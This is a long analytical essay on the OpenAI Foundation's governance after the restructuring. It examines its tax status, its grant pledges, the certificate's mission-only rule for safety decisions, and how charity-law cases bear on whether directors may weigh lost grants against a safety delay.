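After the restructuring, some commentators speculated that OpenAI's nonprofit had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill, senior scholar in residence on nonprofit law at UCLA's law school, concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. She also examines what would follow if it lost that status.

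The speculation is understandable because the tax code presumes that a charity is a private foundation unless it fits an exception. The most common exception is for charities with broad public support. Under the usual test, a charity qualifies if at least a third of its support over five years came from the public or the government. It can also qualify with as little as a tenth if other facts show that it is publicly supported. According to Beaty, OpenAI's nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, which does not look like broad support.

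But the test measures the sources of a charity's support, not its wealth. Gains from selling shares don't count as support, so the foundation can become very rich through its OpenAI stock without failing the test for that reason. Dividends do count because they are investment income, and large ones could lower the share of support that comes from the public. If OpenAI began paying dividends and the foundation attracted few donations, the foundation's status might become harder to defend.

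Losing that status would change the forgone-grants argument because the 5% rule would tie the foundation's required grants to the value of its shares. A fall in the share price would then cut the required grants in proportion, whereas today it has no direct effect on what the foundation must spend.

Tax law also generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Unless the law treated OpenAI's business as part of the foundation's charitable program, the foundation might have to sell some of its shares. It would then depend less on the company's value, so a delay would cost it less.

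As a public charity, the foundation faces no legal deadline that could force it to sell shares during a downturn. This also weakens the claim that a delay deprives people of grants, because a foundation that chooses to spend about 0.5% of its wealth a year is already postponing nearly all the good its money could do. It could make up for most losses from a delay by spending a little faster.

### Giving and oversight

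Critics worry more about the attention OpenAI's pledges attract than about whether the company can afford them. Vox reports that some see the donations as a distraction from the company's behavior. Catherine Bracy, founder of the nonprofit TechEquity, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. She told Vox that OpenAI would never make a decision that was bad for the company.

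Bracy made that prediction in March 2026. OpenAI's pauses later that year are some evidence against it, because they probably hurt the company. They don't refute it, since ignoring a serious security incident could have hurt the company more.

The critics have a stronger case on hiring. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to run grant programs, finance and operations. In August it described similar positions: a head of Alzheimer's work, a head of talent, and chiefs of staff for two grant programs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company; the SSC consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain also objected to the foundation's role as a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, because other technology companies appeared to be paying for their partnerships out of corporate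 funds.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, says that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, where they are supposed to protect the mission "even as they seek higher valuations". The other two are Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined on September 9, 2026, filling the second foundation-only seat that the state agreements required. His appointment adds safety expertise to the foundation, but not the staff that Not For Private Gain asked for.

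The foundation says that its grants are part of the mission and that it is a separate, independent organization. Its life sciences program will look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in patients, test whether existing drugs can treat it, and open up health data for other researchers. The program is also meant to attract money and expertise to underfunded deadly diseases. The AI resilience program covers engineered pandemics, attacks on critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people.

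Zaremba's case for the resilience program also supports giving it time. He compares AI with electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions until cities had insulated wires, circuit breakers, safety codes and independent testing bodies. He writes that those protections took decades, while AI is developing in years, and that society must build its defenses alongside the technology. If so, a delay can make the foundation's grants more valuable by giving the programs they fund more time. For example, a program to detect new pathogens does more good if it is running before the release of a model that could help design them. The forgone-grants argument accounts for the money such programs lose in a delay but not for this benefit.

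### Separating the pledges from the share price

The foundation could remove much of the pressure by selling shares before it has to. Eyes on OpenAI wants it to diversify in case AI valuations collapse, and doing so would also protect its independence on safety. At the March valuation, selling about 13% of the stake and putting the proceeds into safe assets would cover the whole $25 billion pledge, so no later delay could affect it. However, the foundation would have to find buyers for that much stock in a company that is not yet listed, and it may not want to sell if it expects the shares to keep rising.

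California separated charitable assets more thoroughly in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that those deals put the assets into independent foundations with their own governance, such as the California Endowment. OpenAI could adapt that model without giving up nonprofit control, because the foundation appoints the company's directors through its Class N stock. A separate charity could hold the ordinary shares and make the grants, while the foundation kept the Class N stock and the Safety and Security Committee. The directors who decide on a delay would then have no grant pledges of their own to protect.

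## What OpenAI's legal documents let directors weigh on safety

OpenAI has not moved its grants into a separate charity. Its main protection against financial pressure is a rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety issues. Whether lost grants count as part of the mission depends on a few phrases that OpenAI negotiated with two attorneys general in 2025, and no court appears to have interpreted them yet.

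### The earlier operating agreement

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company. Under its operating agreement (the contract that governs such a company), its duty to the mission and to the principles of the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted this central passage in a May letter to the attorneys general. OpenAI stressed on its website that every investor and employee was subject to the agreement. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that investors were also warned that they could lose their money and would be wise to view it "in the spirit of a donation".

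This rule applied to everything the company did, including pricing, hiring and lobbying. But it only ranked the mission above profit, so directors could still consider profit. If two release dates were equally good for the mission, they could choose the more profitable one.

The nonprofit's directors tested that ranking in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". In their reported remarks, neither Kwon nor the director mentioned the grants that the company could no longer fund if it collapsed. The nonprofit's direct stake was reportedly small at the time.

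Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to write the same priority into the new company's certificate of incorporation and apply it to all decisions. The attorneys general obtained terms that cover fewer decisions but are stricter where they apply.

### The mission-only rule

Article III of the certificate, which Fried and Reiter quote, defines the company's mission and names "conducting and/or funding" AI research as one way to pursue it. Under the mission-only rule that follows, the board must consider only the mission on safety and security issues and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

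Paragraph 8 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General describes the same rule and adds that it covers "all actions and decisions" of the SSC's members in that role. Delaware's statement of no objection contains a matching paragraph.

The operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit whenever the two conflicted. The mission-only rule goes further and bars directors from considering stockholders' profit on safety questions, even to break a tie.

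The certificate also protects directors who follow the rule. Following it satisfies their fiduciary duties, and neither they nor the company's officers have "any liability whatsoever" for complying or helping others comply. A stockholder who lost billions because of a safety delay would therefore be unlikely to win damages from the directors. The clause does not protect a director who blocked a delay to support the share price.

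### Why Delaware law permits the rule

A Delaware board gets its authority from section 141(a) of the state's corporate statute (Delaware Code, *§ 141. Board of directors*), under which it manages the corporation's business "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's certificate. Section 102(b)(1) lets a certificate include terms "limiting and regulating" the directors' powers, provided those terms don't conflict with state law. FindLaw's *Jones Apparel*, an article about removing a board's discretion through a charter provision, sets out both sections. Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum cites section 141(a) as the basis for the mission-only rule.

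The rule is hard to remove because it is in the certificate. The company's directors could drop an ordinary internal policy by a vote, but they need the foundation's written approval to amend Article III. California must get notice before the foundation agrees to change the company's mission. The notice clause doesn't mention the mission-only rule, although deleting the rule would contradict paragraph 8.

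### The ordinary duty to balance

On other matters, the company's directors have the usual duty of PBC directors under section 365(a) to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit. The statute assigns no weights. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could weight all three equally, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. They could also give profit more weight than the other two. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* warned before the restructuring that a PBC's board may choose profit over purpose, even when a nonprofit has picked its members. Latsonas (2026) notes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts have given no guidance on how to strike the balance.

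Stockholders would find a balancing decision hard to challenge. Section 365(b) protects informed and disinterested directors unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" their decision. While the company is unlisted, only holders of at least 2% of its shares, worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation, can sue over such a decision. Even a director who lost would not normally owe damages without a conflict of interest.

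On an ordinary business question, then, the directors can consider the forgone-grants argument without any special reading of the documents. The foundation and Microsoft are both stockholders, and the directors may weigh the losses of each as part of the stockholders' interests.

A critic could object that the mission-only rule conflicts with section 365's balancing requirement, because it makes directors ignore stockholders on safety. OpenAI's drafters seem to have anticipated this objection. In the certificate, the rule follows the words "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors", so the company struck the balance in advance and gave the mission all the weight on safety. That answer is sensible but untested in court. If a judge rejected it, directors would have to balance interests on safety too, and they could consider the foundation's lost share value.

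### Two readings of a lost grant

In the earlier worked example, a delay reduced the value of the foundation's stake by $9.5 billion. On the stockholder reading of the mission-only rule, directors must ignore that loss because the foundation is a stockholder and its shares are a financial interest. On the mission reading, they may count it because the money would have paid for grants that advance the mission.

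The text more plainly supports the stockholder reading. The foundation owns the same ordinary shares as everyone else, and the rule has no exception for stockholders that are charities. OpenAI's lawyers settled the rule and the foundation's 26% stake in the same transaction, so they can hardly have overlooked the stake. They also knew how to separate the foundation's roles. Paragraph 7 of the California memorandum protects it "in its capacity as a holder of Class N Common Stock", but no similar provision lets directors consider the value of its ordinary shares on a safety issue.

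The phrase about stockholders' pecuniary interests also appears in the PBC statute, where it covers the returns of every stockholder. A university endowment or pension fund that invests in a PBC has a pecuniary interest in it, even if it spends the returns on good causes. It would be odd for the phrase to cover a charity's returns in the statute but not in OpenAI's certificate.

Defenders of the mission reading can answer that the foundation has no owners to enrich. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the foundation's founding documents, under which it exists for its charitable purpose and not for "the private gain of any person". When the foundation loses money, the loss falls on the people it would have helped, rather than on investors as it would at Microsoft. The law doesn't require each effect of a decision to fit only one category, so the same $9.5 billion could be both a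 stockholder's loss and a setback for the mission.

OpenAI has encouraged this view of the stake. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that large shareholdings would give the nonprofit "expanded resources". The mission's definition also includes the word "funding", which suggests that the mission can include paying for other people's work.

That word strengthens the case for some grants more than others. The definition refers to funding AI research, which fits much of the foundation's AI resilience program. A separate sentence lets the company support educational and economic initiatives and help distribute the technology's benefits. But that sentence comes after the definition of "the Mission", and it describes what the company "may also" do. A grant to a legal aid office or a jobs program is therefore harder to count as part of the mission as the certificate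 defines it.

Research on Alzheimer's disease could qualify as part of the mission if it used advanced AI to find treatments. If funding from AI profits were enough to qualify, any good deed funded by OpenAI's shares would be part of the mission. This is a problem for the forgone-grants argument, because medical research can probably use billions of extra dollars better than AI safety research can, but the certificate covers AI research more clearly.

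A broader mission makes the mission reading easier to defend. The 2019 operating agreement referred to "safe" AGI, while the current definition requires only that AGI benefit humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed safety from the mission statement in its tax filings, and quoted Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor, who saw the change as a sign that profits now came first. But the tax form does not determine what the certificate means. The California memorandum ties the mission to the wording of the foundation's founding document, and the mission-only rule exists specifically for safety.

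### Which reading fits better

The words "or any other interest" rule out several versions of the forgone-grants argument. In a safety decision, directors cannot consider the foundation's interest in having a large budget or a food bank's interest in getting a grant, just as they cannot consider the value of the foundation's shares. The ordinary balancing test would include the food bank's interest among those of people affected by the company's conduct, but the extra words exclude that whole group's interests from the safety decision.

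Still, the phrase can't settle the dispute alone, because it excludes only what lies outside the mission. The potential victims of an AI accident are also people the company's conduct affects, and their safety counts because protecting them is part of the mission. If funding a cure is equally part of the mission, the phrase doesn't exclude it. A director who relies on the mission reading must therefore show that particular grants would help ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not just that the foundation would be poorer.

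The attorneys general's stated aims mostly support the stockholder reading. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote that Attorney General Kathy Jennings had wanted the "public safety mission" to have primacy, "not to be diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC". The company's financial interests would indirectly dilute that mission if directors could count a fall in the company's value against a safety measure because a charity bears part of the loss. California's memorandum requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, so that their duties run "to the mission, not to private or other interests".

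Jennings also wanted the nonprofit to get a fair amount in the restructuring. A defender of the mission reading can cite this as proof that the nonprofit's wealth matters, but a regulator can insist that a charity be paid a fair price for what it gives up without wanting the payment to influence later safety decisions.

The most serious problem with the mission reading is that it would leave little of the rule. The foundation owns roughly 22% of the company, so every dollar that stockholders lose includes about 22 cents that could have gone to grants. A director who wanted to protect the share price could cite those 22 cents instead, and nobody could tell whether the director cared about the grants or about Microsoft's returns.

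The rule would still have some effect under the mission reading. In the example of a 5% fall, directors could count the foundation's $9.5 billion loss but not the other $33.1 billion. The financial pressure against a delay would be a little over a fifth as strong as if they could count the whole loss. But courts generally avoid interpretations that give a clause little effect, and this clause was one of the main conditions on which the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead.

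Fried and Reiter give another argument for the stockholder reading, comparing the foundation with the trust that controls The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. The trust's purpose is to provide income for a school, so lower profits at Hershey directly harm that purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose concerns AGI's effect on humanity, and in their view it does not include creating value for the company's investors. They also observe that the foundation's directors have more money to give to causes they favor when profits rise. This gives the directors a motive to prefer the mission reading, so there is reason to be wary when they invoke it.

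On balance, the stockholder reading is better, but it can't rule out every financial consideration. The mission includes conducting AI research, and a company with no cash cannot test its models or pay people to make them safe. Directors may reasonably ask whether a delay would leave enough money for that work. They can answer without knowing what anyone's shares are worth, because the question is about what the company can do for the mission.

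### Decisions the rule may not reach

The scope of "safety and security" is unpublished. The attorneys general said only that it includes everything the SSC decides, so the committee's own agenda is part of the definition. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the relevant terms of its contract with the SSC.

Outside experts differ on how much the phrase will cover. Fried and Reiter think safety issues are probably part of many AI projects, so the rule could apply to a wide range of decisions. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering areas such as lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. If OpenAI lobbied against a law requiring safety tests, its directors could probably treat that as an ordinary business matter and weigh stockholders' profits.

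Financing and a stock market listing look even more like ordinary business, as does the overall pace of development, at least until someone raises a specific danger. Yet such decisions can determine how much a later delay will cost. Suppose the company's directors lawfully take stockholders' interests into account and sign a huge data center contract that requires fast revenue growth. A year later the SSC considers halting a model, and managers reply that the company can't make its payments without the release. The contract now threatens the company's ability to do any safety work. The mission-only rule would apply to the decision to halt the model, but it might not have applied to signing the contract that made a halt so dangerous for the company.

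The certificate clearly applies the rule to the company's board, but less clearly to its officers. The liability protection covers officers, but the sentence that creates the duty does not mention them, even though managers make many decisions about delays before a board sees them. Paragraph 8 extends the rule to decisions by the SSC's members. The wording is awkward because the SSC belongs to the foundation, and one corporation's certificate does not normally set duties for another's committee. The evident purpose is to keep stockholders' financial interests out of the committee's decisions as well.

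The foundation's full board has a looser duty, which gives its directors more room than the company's directors to weigh the forgone-grants argument. Under paragraph 5 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, they owe duties to the foundation, the mission and the public, and must act with loyalty and care. The paragraph does not bar them from considering stockholders' financial interests, and a duty to the foundation itself could plausibly include looking after its property.

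Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. When they discuss a dangerous model as company directors, they must ignore the share price, but as foundation directors they may have to discuss how much the foundation's shares in the company are worth. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles separate. The annual training is meant to help, but the company's chief compliance officer gives it with outside lawyers.

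Enforcement is difficult because a director's thoughts are private. A vote against a delay looks the same whether the director doubted the risk or worried about the value of the shares. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, showing that the SSC considered only the mission in important decisions.

### The promise to stop and assist

The OpenAI Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI, OpenAI will stop competing with it and assist it instead. Keeping that promise would require OpenAI to give up far more than a delay would. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI made the promise because it feared a late race toward AGI that would leave no time for safety precautions.

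A company that stopped competing in its main business would lose much of its value. If OpenAI's value fell by half from the March 2026 figure, the foundation would lose about $95 billion, ten times the loss in the worked example. Directors who counted all the grants that money could fund would have a reason to break the promise almost every time it applied. The promise makes sense only if OpenAI can serve its mission while giving up that much financial value.

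Under its Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to bring about beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain similarly states that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission". If the mission doesn't require OpenAI to build AGI itself, it is hard to argue that it requires OpenAI's shares to hold their value.

OpenAI agreed to the Charter again in October 2025, when the foundation was about to receive $130 billion of shares, and the stop-and-assist promise stayed in without an exception for lost grants. This weakens the objection that OpenAI wrote the Charter in 2018, before it had a for-profit subsidiary, when there was no valuable stake to lose.

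Whether the promise binds the company is less certain. The operating agreement contractually put the Charter's principles ahead of profit. The new company's certificate doesn't contain them, and Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise would have to be in the certificate to be legally binding. The California memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it one of the key concessions the state had won.

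The attorneys general could try to enforce that commitment, and disputes over the California memorandum go to the state's Superior Court in San Francisco. But the commitment's language is vague, so a judge would have to decide which rival was aligned with the right values, how close it was to AGI, and whether using a set of principles means following each one. Latsonas similarly finds the Charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" too broad to constrain anyone.

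By September 2026 the promise was still on OpenAI's website, but Not For Private Gain found little sign of how the company regarded it or would carry it out. The question may soon become practical, since Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. For now the Charter is more useful as evidence of what the mission means than as an enforceable rule, and that evidence favors the stockholder reading.

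### A six-month delay under both readings

Suppose a new model has passed the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the SSC has seen signs that the model could help attackers disable hospital computer systems. The committee considers halting the release for six months while researchers build better safeguards.

If the halt pushed all of OpenAI's profits back by six months and investors discounted future profits at 10% a year, the company's value would fall by about 4.7%. At the March valuation, that is a loss of about $40 billion, of which the foundation would bear about $8.8 billion. Suppose also that the public would lose $2 billion in benefits by waiting for the model, that a serious attack would do $1 trillion of harm, and that each dollar of grants does one dollar of good. The SSC's experts estimate that the new safeguards would make such an attack half a percentage point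 less likely.

The delay then prevents an expected $5 billion of harm. On the stockholder reading, the SSC compares that with the $2 billion of lost benefits, leaves out the whole $40 billion, and halts the release. It can also ask whether a rival will release a similar model in the meantime and whether six months is long enough to build the safeguards.

On the mission reading, the SSC also counts the foundation's $8.8 billion, which raises the cost of the delay to $10.8 billion. The delay no longer looks worthwhile, so OpenAI releases the model.

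With these numbers, the two readings lead to different decisions if the delay would make the attack between 0.2 and 1.08 percentage points less likely. Both favor release below that range and delay above it. If the attack would do $10 trillion of harm, the half-point reduction is worth $50 billion and the SSC halts the model on either reading. The wording dispute therefore matters most for moderately dangerous models, where directors must rely heavily on judgment.

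The halt would also lead to other decisions, and different rules would govern them:

| Decision | Who makes it | Duty | Whether the foundation's $8.8 billion loss may count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the release | SSC | Mission only | Only on the mission reading |
| Extend the halt to a year | Company's board | Mission only | Only on the mission reading |
| Sell new shares to replace lost revenue | Company's board | Balance three interests | Yes, along with other stockholders' losses |
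| Replace company directors who resist the halt | Foundation's full board | General duty to the foundation, the mission and the public | The documents leave this open |

Managers could also present the delay to the board as a question of launch timing, without mentioning safety, and the directors might then think they were free to balance competing interests. The SSC can prevent this by taking up the matter itself, since all of its decisions count as safety and security issues.

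The share sale is harder to keep separate. To approve it, the company's directors would need an estimate of how much the halt had reduced the share price. Most of them also sit on the foundation's board, and some sit on the SSC. If the SSC met a week later to decide whether to lift the halt early, those members would already know what each extra month of the halt was costing the foundation.

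## What charity law requires of the foundation's directors

The mission-only rule does not cover the foundation's full board. If company directors resisted a six-month halt and the board had to decide whether to replace them, the state agreements would not settle whether it could consider the $8.8 billion in value that the foundation's shares might lose. The board would have to turn to general charity law, much of which comes from court decisions about hospitals and family foundations.

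### Care, loyalty and obedience

Charity directors in the United States owe the same two basic duties as business directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and give each decision proper attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the organization rather than for themselves or anyone else. Many lawyers add a duty of obedience, which requires directors to stay faithful to the charity's stated purpose.

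Lawyers disagree about whether obedience is a separate duty. Some think the duty of loyalty already covers it, because a charity has no owners and its directors can be loyal only to its purpose. Others accept obedience as an ideal for boards but doubt that courts should enforce it, since judges would have to decide what a vaguely worded purpose requires.

The forgone-grants argument depends on what the directors must be loyal to. If they owe loyalty to the foundation as an organization, with its programs and investments, a fall in the share price harms it directly. If they owe loyalty to the mission, the fall is a harm only to the extent that it makes AGI less likely to benefit humanity.

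Under either view, directors would be careless to order a long halt without asking what would be lost, or to refuse one without reading the test results. The full board can therefore ask for an estimate of the loss, but it still has to decide whether the loss is a reason against the delay.

### Goals and assets in Oberly v. Kirby

The Delaware case with the most bearing on that question is the state Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). It concerned the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a non-stock charitable corporation like OpenAI's foundation. The Kirby Foundation owned 15% of a company called Alleghany, and those shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Fred Kirby chaired Alleghany and was also president of the foundation's board. He removed his three siblings from that board, and they sued.

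Delaware's attorney general joined the case and also challenged a 1985 deal in which the foundation swapped its Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. The court rejected every claim and wrote that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A charity has no legal power to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals or jeopardizes its assets.

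A defender of the forgone-grants argument can point out that the court named goals and assets separately. On that reading, an action that endangers the assets is unlawful even if it doesn't harm the goals. The court also credited Kirby with the foundation's growth under his direction, from $15 million to $195 million in assets and from $200,000 to $8 million in yearly giving. It excused him for keeping most of the money in one company's stock because the stock had done well.

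An advocate of delay can cite the same sentence, in which the court said the special duty exists because the charity has a "limited charitable purpose". The assets need protection because the purpose depends on them. If the duty were to preserve wealth for its own sake, every grant would breach it, since every grant leaves a charity poorer. The word "jeopardizes" also suggests something worse than an ordinary loss. If the company's value fell by 5%, the OpenAI Foundation would still own about $180 billion of shares.

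The two charities also do different work. The court described the Kirby Foundation as being in the "business" of "holding investment securities and donating its profits to charity". For a charity like that, less money almost always means less charity. It gave away about 4% of its assets a year, so a fall in their value would soon have reduced its grants. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend about 0.5% of its wealth in a year, and its work also includes controlling a company.

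*Oberly* therefore supports treating the assets as a means that the directors must look after. They can't waste money, and if two safety measures would reduce a risk equally, they should choose the cheaper one, though the mission-only rule may forbid the SSC from doing even that. A duty to accept a more dangerous release for the sake of the share price is much harder to derive from the decision.

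### The hospital that wanted to run clinics

Two other courts have ruled against boards that wanted to give up a charity's main work and spend the proceeds on other good causes, even though both boards had respectable plans.

*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (California Court of Appeal, 1977) arose when a Catholic charity in Los Angeles leased out its hospital for 25 years, with options for 20 more. The tenant guaranteed rent of at least $800,000 a year for the first two years and $1 million a year after that. The charity kept its outpatient clinic and planned to spend much of the rent on more clinics to give free care to poor people in east and south central Los Angeles.

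The charity's articles of incorporation listed its purposes as establishing and operating a hospital and providing many kinds of medical care. Nobody claimed that an outpatient clinic was equivalent to a hospital. The charity argued that its purposes were broad enough to cover clinics, and that the court should interpret them in light of its past conduct.

The court held that the charity could spend some of its money on clinics, as it had before, but could not abandon its hospital for them, because running a hospital was its main purpose. The court inferred that purpose from the charity's articles of incorporation and from how the charity had presented itself to the public for decades.

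Under California law, the charity held its assets in trust for its stated purpose, and doing more good elsewhere did not release the board from that purpose. The clinics might well have helped more poor people per dollar than the hospital, but the judges did not compare the good that each would do.

This is a problem for the forgone-grants argument, which relies on that kind of comparison. A judge following *Queen of Angels* would first ask whether the grants serve the purpose for which the foundation holds its assets, and would consider their value only if they do.

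### The hospital on valuable land

Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital was a respected specialty hospital in New York that also trained doctors. Its corporate purposes included running a hospital, treating diseases of the eye, ear, nose and throat, and maintaining a postgraduate medical school, according to Quimbee's *Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*. In 1999 its board decided to close the hospital, sell the valuable Manhattan property, and use the money for diagnostic and treatment centers in poorer neighborhoods.

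New York law required the board to get a court's approval for the sale, which the state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, opposed. The board had to show that the price and terms were fair and that the sale would promote the charity's purposes, and the judge found that it had shown neither.

The judge thought the duty of obedience required the directors to put the hospital's historic mission first. According to LexPlug's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, a board may sell everything to fund a new mission only as a carefully chosen last resort, not for convenience because the land has become valuable. The directors had adopted the new mission largely to suit the sale.

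Critics could make a similar complaint about OpenAI. The foundation announced its $25 billion program for health and AI resilience on the day it received $130 billion of shares. If the health program came after the shares, it is weak evidence of what the charity was for.

The foundation is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law would normally govern its directors' duties, and neither hospital case would bind a Delaware court. But California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in California and could rely on *Queen of Angels* there.

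### Whether grantmaking is the substitute

The hospital cases fit OpenAI's abandoned 2024 restructuring plan best. Like the hospital boards, OpenAI's directors would have given up a central activity for money to spend on other causes. But the foundation kept control under the current structure, so the comparison now depends on whether overseeing AI is the foundation's core work.

OpenAI's founding document lends support to the argument against safety-motivated delays. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Musk v. Altman quotes the specific purpose that the founders gave the nonprofit in 2015, which was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Read literally, this purpose makes OpenAI a funder, and it includes nothing about controlling a company or delaying a model.

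The 2015 clause is about funding AI, and it says that "the resulting technology will benefit the public", which gives the directors a reason to care about the technology's effects. Under it, they could easily justify a grant for AI safety research but not one to a food bank. The founders had separately agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". The foundation's present mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is wider than the 2015 wording but is still about the effects of AGI.

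The nonprofit's later history strengthens the case for oversight. According to the order, after the nonprofit created the for-profit business in 2019, it transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed to that business. It then had no researchers of its own, so it could affect AGI mainly by controlling the company. In a loose sense, it received its shares in exchange for its original work.

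If Queen of Angels had kept the right to close unsafe wards when it leased out its hospital, that right would have been what remained of its hospital work. Closing a ward that an inspector had reported as dangerous would have reduced the rent. If the board had left the ward open and defended itself by pointing to the clinics that the rent paid for, a court would probably have been unimpressed. The foundation's power to halt a release is like the right to close a ward, and its grants are like the clinics.

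The comparison is limited because both hospital boards wanted to end their main work permanently, while a foundation that refuses one delay can still order a later one. The court in *Queen of Angels* also allowed the charity to use part of its resources for other purposes. Directors who approve a single release partly for the sake of the grants would not be abandoning the mission. If they based every such decision on the share price, the foundation would keep its legal powers but no longer use them for their intended purpose.

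### Whether control has a price

Critics of the 2024 plan argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of OpenAI. If the directors protected the value of the foundation's shares by deciding against a safety delay, they would be making a similar trade on a smaller scale, giving up one use of that control for money.

In *Oberly*, the attorney general argued that the Kirby Foundation should have shared in the $26 million that Alleghany saved in taxes through the swap. The court disagreed, because a fair price depends on what the shares are worth "in the Foundation's hands, not in Alleghany's hands". That rule weakened the foundation's claim to a better price, but it would help a charity whose property is worth more to its mission than to any buyer.

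A buyer would pay for control of OpenAI based on the profit it expected. For the foundation, control is also valuable because it could prevent accidents. If control made a $100 trillion catastrophe half a percentage point less likely, it would be worth $500 billion to the public, more than two and a half times the value of the foundation's whole stake at the March 2026 valuation.

The critics exaggerate when they say control has "no price". If control reduced the same risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would be worth $10 billion on this measure, and money could make up for losing it. Control that the directors never intend to use would be worth even less. The critics' better point is that directors can learn very little from OpenAI's share price about what control is worth to the mission.

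### The reply from discretion

The best reply to the hospital cases is that OpenAI's purpose is much broader than running a hospital. Directors could try to ensure that AGI benefits humanity by building it carefully, controlling the company that builds it, or paying for research and defenses. If they decide that an extra billion dollars for AI resilience would help more than a three-month delay, they can say they are choosing between two ways of serving the same mission.

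Katz (2005), in *Let Charitable Directors Direct*, argued that trust law should not limit a board's discretion over a charitable corporation's mission or its unrestricted assets. Katz acknowledged that directors' aims may diverge from those of a charity's founders and donors, and that this is sometimes a failure of accountability.

Delaware law takes a similar approach. The state's courts judge a charitable corporation's board by corporate law, which is more flexible than trust law. The Delaware Supreme Court first took that position in *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, a dispute over one charity's grant of 55% of its assets to another, and confirmed it in *Oberly*. The court reasoned that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust also chooses the looser rules.

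Delaware judges would probably give OpenAI's directors more discretion than California judges gave Queen of Angels. But the directors could use that discretion only to choose how to serve the mission, not to replace it. Grants for protecting computer systems against AI attacks clearly serve the mission, whereas Alzheimer's research would need some link to AGI beyond the source of its funding.

Broad discretion also doesn't establish the conclusion of the forgone-grants argument, which is that directors *should* count the lost grants as a cost of delay. It shows at most that they are allowed to, and if it lets them put the grants ahead of a delay, it also lets them choose the delay.

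### How a court would treat either decision

Judges rarely overturn a board's good-faith decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves and honestly believed they were acting in the organization's interest, and it does not ask whether it would have made the same choice. *Oberly* extends similar protection to charities, so a court cannot second-guess "the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by their directors.

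The protection covers decisions in both directions, but the directors' reasons can take them outside it:

| Decision | The directors' reason | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Test results showed a serious risk, and the board accepted a possible $8.8 billion loss | The court defers to the board |
| Release | Experts thought the risk small, and a rival was about to release a similar model | The court defers to the board |
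| Release | The board believed the risk was serious but wanted more money for grants | The attorney general could argue that the release threatened the charity's goals |
| Release | Directors wanted to protect the value of their own shares | The directors lose the rule's protection and may have to prove the decision was fair |

The third row is the forgone-grants argument on its own, and no court appears to have decided a case like it. The directors would say they had weighed one part of the mission against another, and the attorney general would answer that they had knowingly accepted a danger to the public to raise money.

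*Oberly*'s test treats threats to goals and threats to assets alike, but it would usually favor a delay. Losing $8.8 billion from a $190 billion stake would hardly jeopardize the foundation's assets as a whole, while a model that could help attackers disable hospitals may well threaten its goals. Yet the threat must be "palpable and identifiable", and experts often disagree about how dangerous a model is, so a board that chose the more optimistic of two serious estimates would probably be legally safe.

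The financial case against a delay would be stronger if the delay were extremely costly. Directors who halted everything for years on thin evidence, until the company ran out of money, could face a real claim that they had jeopardized the charity's assets. They could still reply that a charity may spend its wealth on its purpose. One of OpenAI's directors took a similar view in 2023, when she said the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

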